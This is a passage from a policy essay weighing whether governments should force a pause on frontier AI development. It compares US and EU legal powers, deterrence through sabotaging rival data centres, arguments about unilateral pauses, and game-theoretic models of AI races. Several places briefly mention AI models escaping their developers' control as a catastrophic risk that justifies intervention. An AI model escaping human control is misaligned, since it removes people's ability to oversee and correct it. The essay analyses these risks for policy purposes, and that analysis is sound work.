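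The powers available or proposed in 2026 differ mainly in what officials must show before using them. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals in the United States. Anthropic privately circulated a draft of another US proposal until it leaked in October.

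| Law or proposal | What the government could do | What it takes | Closest intervention principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach | Just cause, in the form of a wrong already done |
| EU AI Act | Restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | A judgement that this is necessary and appropriate | Last resort, read as necessity |
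| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Suspend development, release or internal use | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Just cause, in the strict form used for war |
| MONITOR Act | Withhold approval for release | The developer must obtain approval first | Legitimate authority |
| SAFE AI Act | Block a model, or limit how fast capabilities grow | Failure to meet federal safety standards, or unacceptable danger | Proportionality |
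| Anthropic draft | Ask a federal judge to halt release or use | Proof of a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Just cause and legitimate authority |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power follows the rules for war most closely. The summary from Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and calls it imminent if it is present or impending. A developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, as the principle of last resort requires. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding. To halt a developer for a year, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, and would have to show each time that the risk was still imminent.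 These limits guard against the endless pause Bostrom fears, but they also make the power nearly useless for slowing development before a crisis.

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the version she outlined in November would let more protective state laws stand.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced in December, would shift the burden of proof from officials to developers. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials would not have to prove an emergency to stop a release. Companies that sell medicines are ordinarily treated this way, whereas the equivalent for a country would be having to prove its peaceful intentions before it could raise an army.

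The SAFE AI Act would go further than either by placing government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Of the three proposals, this comes closest to authorising a forced pause. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, and much of the danger it addresses could arrive before then.

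Anthropic's draft sets much the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act but makes the power to suspend a model harder to use. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, Reuters reports, the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could act. Requiring a judge's agreement is a sensible answer to Bullock's worry about vindictive presidents, but it causes delay, since the judge has to weigh technical evidence while the risk is supposedly imminent. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic seems to fear a government that enforces rules against the company more than one that can't enforce them against everybody.

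A law's definitions can matter as much as its thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

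All these thresholds concern how dangerous a model or its developer is. A Commerce Secretary could satisfy nearly any of them while expecting a foreign developer to release an equivalent model the following week. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting help with making a biological or cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". Officials therefore could not block a model for giving people help they can already get, which rules out some pointless orders. But this test is based on what is available today, whereas the success of a pause depends on what rivals will make available during it.

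There are good reasons to leave a success condition out of a statute. The condition would invite developers to defend themselves by pointing to one another, and judges are poorly placed to forecast what the Chinese government will do. Officials could still apply the condition themselves before deciding to use a power the law gives them.

### Developers beyond the law's reach

A domestic company can gain some of a foreign state's independence by moving abroad. It would have to leave its data centres behind, but its engineers can emigrate, and a trained model fits on a few portable drives. Its home government can forbid the transfer and punish anyone who stays behind. Once the model and its makers are under another government's protection, though, the home government has to rely on persuasion, sanctions or force, as it would with any foreign rival. The threat of leaving can also be enough to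 stop legislators from passing a rule.

Foreign developers have this protection from the start. Even a measure formally aimed only at a company may look like an attack on its country. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of Chinese military researchers who, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. American officials would probably not have reassured them by insisting that DeepMind was a private firm.

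Enforcement is also difficult. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for writing rules about AI but a poor one for enforcing them. Inspectors can examine centrifuges, whereas AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and skilled people scattered across the world economy. This may be too pessimistic about the most advanced models, because training them still takes many thousands of specialised chips, and a building full of those is hard to hide.

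A state's AI project is also hard to defend, and some strategists want to exploit that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack if possible and by striking its data centres if necessary. Ideally no attack would be needed, because the threat of sabotage would deter states from trying.

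A strike on a foreign state to stop it training a model would be an actual intervention, so the full conditions for force apply. The proposed just cause is weak by orthodox standards, since training a model is not an imminent attack. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that AI could give one country a decisive and lasting advantage over all the others. A neutral body would be unlikely to authorise the strike, because the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions. Right intention would also be hard to establish, because the attacker would benefit so much from keeping its own lead.

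Proportionality is the greatest obstacle. Engineers and guards work in data centres, the power stations that supply them may also supply hospitals, and, worse, the attack might start a war. Suppose that striking a rival's data centres had a 20% chance of reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. As in the earlier example, that would save 16 million lives in expectation. If the strike also had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 500 million people, it would cause 25 million deaths in expectation. The strike would need about a 31% chance of success to break even, before counting anyone who died in the strike itself. For this kind of reason, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty judged that force against a major power would almost certainly fail its test.

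A cyberattack that secretly ruined a training run would kill nobody directly, so it is easier to justify. But the victim might not know how far the sabotage would go, and could retaliate against something more important than a data centre. The attack might also cause only a short delay if the developer had kept copies of its work and started again.

Merely threatening sabotage would do much less harm, if the threat worked. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a world in which countries hold back AI in this way, and rates the risk of war as high. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. Such a world would be stable only if governments could both see and disrupt each other's projects, so developers' security would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign spies. These conditions may roughly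 hold while training requires enormous data centres, but that could change. A threat also works only if the other side believes it, so a government that makes one has to prepare to carry out sabotage it may have no right to commit.

The principle of last resort requires a government to consider other ways of removing the reason for an attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show restraint by making it credible that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A public promise would help a little, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. However, a state that expected to gain overwhelming power might make the promise in bad faith and break it once its reputation no longer mattered. Sincere leaders might also lose office or change their minds. Patell and Guest therefore also look for measures that would make an attack on other nations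 very difficult or impossible, though some of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

They are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether such power is achievable, or whether America would abuse it. A rival with such doubts needs only enough reassurance to make a preventive war look like the worse gamble. Not building the most powerful systems would also reduce the fear, as long as other countries could verify it. A forced pause might therefore make a foreign attack less likely even if no foreign developer slows down, a possible benefit that the usual arguments leave out.

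## The argument over restrictions that rivals will not match

People who oppose a forced pause seldom mention the risk of a foreign attack. They usually argue that a pause in one country is pointless because somebody else will build the same systems anyway. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* recounts an early version by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He worried that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, leaving the outcome to depend on the competence of developers elsewhere. The argument has five steps:

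1. The harm will occur if any developer, anywhere, builds a sufficiently powerful system.
2. The restriction binds developers in only one country.
3. Developers in other countries will build such a system at about the same time, whatever the first country does.
4. The restriction therefore leaves the danger about where it was.
5. It also imposes heavy costs, so it does harm for nothing.

Many people add that the restriction would give the lead to less careful developers or to a hostile government. In the break-even formula, the first four steps amount to a claim that p, the chance of success, is close to zero, and this addition amounts to a claim that q, the chance of backfire, is substantial.

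The third step is a forecast, and the fourth may not follow even if that forecast is right. Suppose five developers are building dangerous systems, each with an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18.5%. If a country stops its only developer, the chance falls to 1 − 0.96^4, or about 15.1%, even though the other four carry on. But if the danger lies in the technology itself, so that either every system goes wrong or none does, stopping one developer does not reduce the risk.

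Which developer stops also matters. If it was unusually careful, with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk falls only from 15.9% to 15.1%. If its staff and customers then move to the other four developers and raise each one's risk to 4.5%, the total rises to 16.8%.

Some sceptics extend the objection to international agreements. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that there were five recognised nuclear-armed states when countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that four more have since acquired nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that the treaty failed, because far more than four states might have acquired them over more than half a century without any limits. An imperfect limit can still be worth having if each additional nuclear state or AI developer adds some danger.

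### Rules against domestic harms

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the China Question* that the first step is false of most regulation. Neighbours can sue a power station that pollutes the air, and the Clean Air Act benefits Americans, whether or not China has similar laws. AI companies can already be liable for libel, trespass and fraud, and it would be hard to argue that they should be exempt until Chinese companies face the same rules. Sunstein imagines a commission that would build on this law, as the Federal Trade Commission builds on older rules about commerce, to protect property and cybersecurity, among other things. Since its purpose would be to prevent harm at home, China's actions would be mostly irrelevant.

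Sunstein says "mostly" because a rule against a domestic harm can still weaken a country against its rivals. A rule meant to stop AI systems from launching cyberattacks might also hold back the systems that defend against such attacks. He therefore supports a commission only if its designers can direct it at serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests.

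His comparison with climate change is less straightforward. Every ton of carbon dioxide a country avoids emitting slightly reduces the harm, including the harm to its own citizens, even if no other country acts. Burning less coal also reduces other pollutants that kill people nearby. Some factories may move abroad, but if their emissions there offset 30% of the reduction, 70% of the climate benefit remains. Sunstein also thinks that acting alone has probably encouraged other countries to act, though he admits that this claim would take a lot to justify.

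In a comment on Sunstein's essay, Matt Reardon objects that carbon emissions are a poor guide to the current debate, because no country can take over the world by emitting the most carbon. He argues that few people doubt some AI rules are worth having regardless of competition. The dispute is about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against extinction, and these would restrict work that might let one country take everything once its AI systems pass some threshold.

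Reardon seems right about which rules are in dispute, but many fall between his cases and Sunstein's. A rule that chatbots must not encourage children to harm themselves protects children even if Chinese chatbots do worse, as long as the government can enforce it against whatever children use at home. A rule that models must not help anyone build a biological weapon depends more on what other countries do, because a terrorist could use a foreign model, and an attack abroad could spread. A halt to training systems that might escape human control depends on other countries the most, since a foreign system that escaped would threaten everyone. The restrictions that could prevent the most harm therefore tend to be the least likely to work. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill described by Free Beacon would outlaw the construction of more AI computing capacity in the United States. It would also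 ban related exports, so it would reach somewhat beyond American developers.

### Stopping alone and keeping a lead

For a long time, most advocates of a pause said they wanted an agreement between countries. Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) is a comic dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing negotiations with China and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone. But by autumn 2026, some people were calling for companies and countries to stop without waiting for others.

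Alexander named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and criticised it in the post *Against SURA*. By his definition, its supporters believe that companies worried about AI must stop building it, that their employees should quit, and that any country that shares this worry should ban or heavily restrict AI progress. They believe this whether or not they expect others to continue, and have no plan for what happens if others do.

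He would prefer a mutual pause among governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. His fallback, which he calls Plan C, is for careful companies to stay ahead. In Vitalik Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), these companies first widen their lead over the careless ones. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they stop racing each other and concentrate on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

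Alexander objects that stopping early may raise the chance of a mutual pause while ruining the fallback. Let a be the chance of a mutual pause, and let S and F be humanity's chances of survival with the pause and with the fallback. The overall chance of survival is aS + (1 − a)F. Suppose that a is 10%, S is 95% and F is 70%, and that a company's decision to stop raises a to 15% but lowers F to 68%. The better odds of a pause add 1.25 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the weaker fallback subtracts 1.7, so stopping slightly lowers the overall chance. If F instead falls from 50% to 48%, the gain is 2.25 points and the loss is still 1.7, so stopping is worthwhile.

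The numbers are invented, but much of the dispute depends on F's value. Alexander has put the overall chance of doom at 25%, and thinks a really good version of his fallback would work at least nine times in ten. Someone who thinks the fallback is nearly hopeless has much less to lose by abandoning it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, considers the fallback Alexander's strongest point, because a mutual pause probably won't happen. But he doubts that every act of stopping damages the fallback, since a researcher who resigns and publicly explains why may make governments more willing to act and the remaining companies more careful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he adds that a careful company that races to stay ahead pushes its competitors to race too, and that it could show them better practices from second place.

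He also argues on moral grounds that people who believe they are building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and he rejects "someone else will do it" as a reason. He concedes that a person should sometimes do a slightly evil thing to prevent a much worse one, but thinks the person should then admit that it is evil.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks what would happen if everybody followed Plan C. In most conflicts, each side thinks it is the good one, so anyone can adopt a plan under which the good side gets the dangerous technology first, including people who are wrong about being good. He compares this with a principle Alexander defended in the 2010s, that people should prefer methods that favour whoever is right, such as honest debate, to methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks the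 careful, regretful version of the race and the openly nationalist version are basically the same plan.

In a reply that appears in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says that he too wants bargaining first, but that when bargaining fails, pressing the better side to surrender makes no sense. He considers war evil but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

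Pace offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government has already broken up the cartels' plot, should it reward the militia or arrest it too? In another, a state stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because a rival is secretly doing the same.

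These cases bring out a danger that Alexander's leave out, which is that a careful developer's own system might kill everyone in the world. Ukraine's army does not risk that by defending Ukraine. But Pace asks what an authority should do after dealing with the worse offender. The American government has no such power over Chinese developers, and the choice is hard only because the worse offender may still be racing. A better comparison might be a Mexican government that can arrest the militia but not the cartels. It would have good reason to make the arrests if the militia itself was likely to destroy the country, but much less reason if only the militia was holding the cartels back.

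### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacks a weak form of the idea. Irving defends a version in which a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments in improving capabilities. The company keeps its staff and moves them to product work and alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. If this does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

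Such a pause need not destroy the fallback, because the company loses only part of its lead and may learn something about safety meanwhile. It also answers some of the doubts raised in the discussion *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*. One participant thought that a pause by Anthropic would be irreversible, that the company could do it only once, and that it had very little chance of leading to a global pause. Under Irving's plan the pause is mostly reversible, because training can resume. But if the first announcement had failed, a second might not impress anyone.

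One response is that a company should promise to stop if its rivals do, and risk nothing until then. Alexander thinks it is easier to get companies to make this promise than to get one to stop outright. Irving disagrees, because the company would have to decide when to stop from ambiguous evidence about other companies' conduct, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

The difficulty returns, however, when a company that has paused must judge whether its rivals are slowing down enough to justify continuing the pause. Rivals may say they are considering a pause while training in secret. If they know the company will resume when they ignore its pause, they also have a reason to ignore it, since they gain ground in the meantime. The plan works only if they prefer a mutual pause to a few months of catching up. A participant in an older discussion, *ai pause will likely backfire*, asked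 advocates of "stop-gap" pauses whether failing to bring about a global pause would leave things worse than never having paused. Under Irving's plan, such a failure would be less worrying because the company can keep the trial short.

### When the state does the stopping

Most of this dispute is about what people and companies choose to do themselves. When a government forces developers to stop, some of the arguments become stronger and others no longer apply.

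Alexander's worry about losing careful developers applies less to national restrictions than to voluntary pauses. If only the companies that worry about safety stop voluntarily, the careless ones take the lead. A government can bind every developer in the country, so its order need not favour the careless ones at home. But foreign developers can continue, and the same problem arises if they are less careful, which depends on the particular companies and countries.

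A government can also arrange a joint halt that companies could not safely arrange themselves. Alexander's second choice is a pause agreed among careful companies, but Lawfare explains that American antitrust law makes such agreements risky. The law against restraining trade applies only to agreements, so a company that pauses independently faces little risk under it, while companies that bind each other to pause face more. A law ordering all of them to stop would remove the need for an agreement.

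On the other hand, a company can define its own pause better than a legislature can define one for everybody. Irving points out that a company can describe the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects. A statute has to cover companies organised in different ways, some of which will look for gaps. *We're Not Ready*, an older post on pauses, warns that a law might ban large training runs while leaving developers free to improve their algorithms and accumulate hardware, which could produce the sudden advance that Bostrom fears at the end of a pause. Directors can also end their company's pause in an afternoon, whereas a law may outlast its purpose unless it has an expiry date.

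The largest difference is between a lone defender and a state. A company that chooses to stop mostly risks its own money, while a government that forces it to stop imposes the losses on others.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about over-regulating AI, because the stakes are minuscule beside those of under-regulating it. She adds that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down by accident, which would not be a disaster. This is a good argument for a restriction that has some chance of preventing the worst outcome. It is much weaker if rivals will produce that outcome anyway, because the government then faces both the disaster and the drawbacks of the restriction.

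A restriction that rivals ignore could still benefit the country that imposes it, by giving officials practice for one that rivals join. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" for a society's ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. A country that has never inspected a data centre or defined a training run in law may be slow to do either in an emergency. A small trial would provide most of that practice, though, so the benefit hardly justifies halting the whole industry for a year.

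### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Some people would refuse to take part even if stopping brought none of these benefits and had no effect on the danger. The best-known example is George, a chemist whom Bernard Williams described in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research, but the colleague points out that it will continue without him. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the work more zealously.

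This is almost exactly the argument for a careful company to stay in the race. A utilitarian would say that George should take the job, since his family would benefit and the weapons would arrive a little later. Williams disagreed. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for what other people do, and that people cannot live with integrity if they must drop their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that the efficient choice.

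Jonathan Glover was less willing to set consequences aside. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he imagined a hundred armed bandits who come upon a hundred villagers at lunch. Each bandit could steal one villager's bowl of a hundred beans, which would be wrong. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that a person who adds an imperceptible amount to a harm is responsible for a share of it.

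Glover's bean example helps answer some excuses that people make about AI. Someone who designs one small component or invests a little money cannot say that the contribution is too small to count. But the example does not settle George's case, in which a replacement does the same work and the total harm stays the same or grows. Glover was sceptical of a strict rule against ever taking part in evil, because a person can follow it to keep himself innocent while others suffer more as a result.

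The replacement argument is also less trustworthy when somebody profits from it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If every developer reasons this way, each can lower its standards because the others might, without checking whether they would. George's colleague, by contrast, has a specific successor in mind.

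Some philosophers and bloggers would settle the matter with a fixed moral rule. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), Alexander explains why it is useful to have rules that people must not break even when breaking them seems to do more good. For example, nobody may assassinate an elected leader, because there is always someone with a gun who thinks the leader's policies are terrible, and without the rule every leader would be in constant danger. Buterin observes that the same reasoning applies to anyone who builds a dangerous system because he trusts himself more than his rivals. A reply, *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, proposes that such rules should take account of what the person believes. That would make a developer who expects a serious chance of extinction more culpable than one who honestly expects none.

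A government that regulates chemists is in a different position from George, however strong these reasons are for him. It does not build the weapons by leaving the laboratory open. If it pays for the research, it can stop paying, just as it can withdraw a developer's subsidies. Closing the laboratory would force the other chemists to stop whether or not they share George's convictions, and his integrity does not justify forcing them if the closure cannot protect anyone.

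### Setting an example

People who stop alone often hope that others will copy them. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors adopt them. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that recruits may name a practice to please their new employer, which would give rivals a false impression of how much the practice matters.

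This argument still depends on success, because an example fails if nobody follows it. Companies are more likely to follow an example when doing so is in their interest. Other companies copied Anthropic's practices because they wanted the same recruits, but a halt to training gives them an incentive not to follow. According to 80,000 Hours, each week that a company holds back lets its rivals attract more customers, investors and researchers with a better model, which is why none wants to slow down first.

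A government that hopes to set an example should be able to say which other governments might follow it, and why. One may fear AI but be unwilling to fall behind, and the example could decide whether it follows. Another may think Americans made up the danger to keep their lead, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry's complaint about fearmongering suggests. A pause that requires a large sacrifice from Americans might at least show that they believe the danger is real. But the government would still be relying on a chance of success, so its forecast should be included in p with the others.

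### Condemnation and punishment

A restriction might also serve to condemn what a developer has done. Scholars have long thought that governments use economic sanctions this way. In a 1967 article on the sanctions against Rhodesia, the peace researcher Johan Galtung doubted that they would bring down its white minority government, and observed that economic hardship can unite a population behind its leaders. But he noted that sanctions can at least express disapproval when war is out of the question and doing nothing would look like complicity. In *International Sanctions as International Punishment* (1989), Kim Richard Nossal argued that sanctions are partly retribution for a wrong, and that this helps explain why governments keep imposing them when they so rarely change the target's behaviour.

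As with the defence of honour, the obvious objection is that a government can condemn a developer in words. The usual answer is that words are easy, and a measure that requires sacrifice proves that the government means them. But making a clinic give up a model proves only that the government is willing to let clinics suffer. A measure proves sincerity best when the government makes the sacrifice itself, for example by giving up a model that its own departments rely on.

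Punishment also requires a wrong and somebody guilty of it, and a pause on every developer above a certain size has neither.

An experiment on punishment suggests another reason for caution. Punishment usually makes the offender suffer and also teaches a lesson that may prevent further offences. Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr separated the two in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014). They let participants pay to punish someone who had broken a social norm, and in some cases that person would never learn of the punishment. Participants often paid even for this hidden punishment, which could not deter anything, both when they were the victims and when they had only watched.

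The experimenters also asked participants why they punished. Those who said they wanted to deter tended to punish in ways that could deter. But what people said about wanting retribution did not predict how much they spent on the hidden punishment, which could serve only retribution. People apparently want to punish even when it does no good, and do not report that desire very accurately.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about government restrictions, because the stakes were small, the participants spent their own money, and a minister who imposes a restriction has advisers, lawyers and critics. It also does not refute philosophers who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits. Still, it gives a reason to doubt officials who feel strongly that a developer must be punished but say they are only trying to protect the public, since they may sincerely misunderstand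 their own motives. One check is to ask whether they would still want the restriction if they learned that it would not reduce the danger at all. If they would, their forecast of its success needs an independent review, because their decision did not depend on it.

### How much others can be made to pay

None of these reasons is worthless, so a government might include them in the calculation. If E is the value of condemning a wrong or refusing to be part of it, measured in the same unit as everything else, a restriction would be justified when

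pB + E > C + qD.

When a restriction can neither succeed nor backfire, this reduces to E > C. In the earlier illustration of a year-long pause, C was a guaranteed loss equivalent to 400,000 lives. No reasonable official would let that many people die to make a condemnation more emphatic, and it is doubtful that letting even one patient die for that purpose would be justified.

Smaller costs are easier to justify. Governments spend taxes on monuments and state funerals, which aren't meant to prevent catastrophes, and few people think this violates the rights of taxpayers who dislike them. If ending a government contract with a reckless developer raised the cost of public services by $1 for each of 300 million citizens, the government could defend the $300 million as the price of not financing the developer. The burden is financial, everybody shares it, and voters can object at the next election.

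The same $300 million cost would be much harder to defend if it fell on 3,000 small firms that had built their businesses on the developer's models. Each would lose $100,000 on average, and some would close. Their owners might condemn the developer as strongly as anyone and still object to paying for the government to express that condemnation.

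## What models predict when one country slows down

The case for a forced pause therefore depends on whether it would reduce the danger even if other countries carried on. In 2026 several researchers modelled what happens when one country slows down. In some of their models, a pause makes everyone considerably safer even if the rival never does the same, but some milder restrictions increase the danger.

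### When pausing is in a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when a purely self-interested state would choose not to race to superintelligence. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W runs from 0, if losing is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a catastrophe with a payoff of −C. The chance of this is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused, but pausing makes a state less likely to win.

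Let L be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. The state does better by pausing alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and by pausing while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

B measures how much racing improves a state's chances. B is smaller when nobody knows what building superintelligence requires, because luck then matters more than speed. The table uses the paper's least favorable case, in which the winner takes everything and B is 1.5. The "clear leader" would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

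| | Two equal states | A clear leader and its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if one state (the leader, if there is one) pauses alone | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| C needed for that state to pause alone | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| C needed for its rival to join the pause | 1.6 | 3.6 |

If two states are evenly matched and one pauses alone, its chance of building the first superintelligence falls from 50% to 18%. The pause barely reduces the risk of catastrophe, because the reckless rival usually wins. A state would accept this only if it thought catastrophe almost nine times as bad as winning is good. A clear leader that pauses still wins 62% of the time, so a careful state usually builds the first superintelligence. If catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and its rival races, and the world is much safer than if both had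 raced.

The thresholds fall if losing matters less or the outcome is more uncertain. For equal states, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the threshold from 8.9 to 5.9, and halving B reduces it to 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising, and point to public letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence about what governments would give up. Most of the polls are American, and Trump has refused to slow down.

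In this model, a state that "pauses" can still win, and its system is then perfectly safe. The model therefore describes slow, careful development better than a legal halt. A state whose developers had stopped work altogether would win less often than the table implies.

### How long a leader can stand still

Players in that game choose only once, whereas a real pause has to end at some point. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower month by month, over the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months.

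The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, it catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ at 13% and u at 3.9, catching up takes about 12 months, twice the original lead.

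Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the rate of diffusion to match it. If the group's judgement is right, the model implies that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader.

If only the leading country pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance is 27%, so the rival's participation adds very little. But this result depends on assuming that the danger ends once either country finishes, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone against the loser's systems. Even a joint 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe without that assumption, compared with 7% when it holds.

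If the leader pauses for more than 12 months, the follower overtakes it but may not stay ahead. If the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower carries on, the leader still reaches the end of the period first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research proceeds at only 13% of the leader's full speed. A long pause would therefore be disastrous only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's computers.

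The leader could also slow down without stopping. At full speed, it uses half its computing power to make models more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.9% without ever losing the lead. At 0.5%, with a quarter of its computing power going to safety research, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. No official could measure the follower's progress accurately enough to choose between these two shares, so a cautious government would stay well above both.

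### How much Chinese developers depend on American ones

Whether the United States resembles Gan's leader depends on how far ahead it is and how much its rivals learn from it. The newsletter ChinaTalk combines several estimates to work this out:

1. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average.
2. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give them a lead of about 13 months.
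3. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes.
4. If they could no longer learn from American models, their lag would therefore grow from seven months to 13 or 14.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. It suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, because Chinese developers can also copy methods that Americans have already tested, or buy older training data cheaply. It also thinks the true lag is about two months longer than Epoch's figure, because American companies often wait months to release their best models. These two adjustments are hard to reconcile with the 13 months in the second step, because subtracting a nine-month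 lag leaves only four months for drafting, unless the advantage in computing power is worth more than the institute thinks.

Some evidence suggests that drafting matters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with the Chinese developer Z.AI said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model. Moonshot, a rival, denies that its recent gains came from distillation.

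ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of American restriction. One limits the inputs to AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase much of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last.

The institute's figures allow a rough check. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives the United States a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about 3.25 months. Halving American computing power would therefore reduce the lead to 9.75 months before drafting. If drafting still reduces the lead by 6.5 months, the United States stays about three months ahead. If drafting always halves the lead, the United States stays nearly five months ahead. Cutting computing power to a quarter would leave no lead on the first assumption and about three months on the second.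 This calculation doesn't cover a ban on using AI to do AI research, which could slow American developers much more if they have come to depend on AI for that work.

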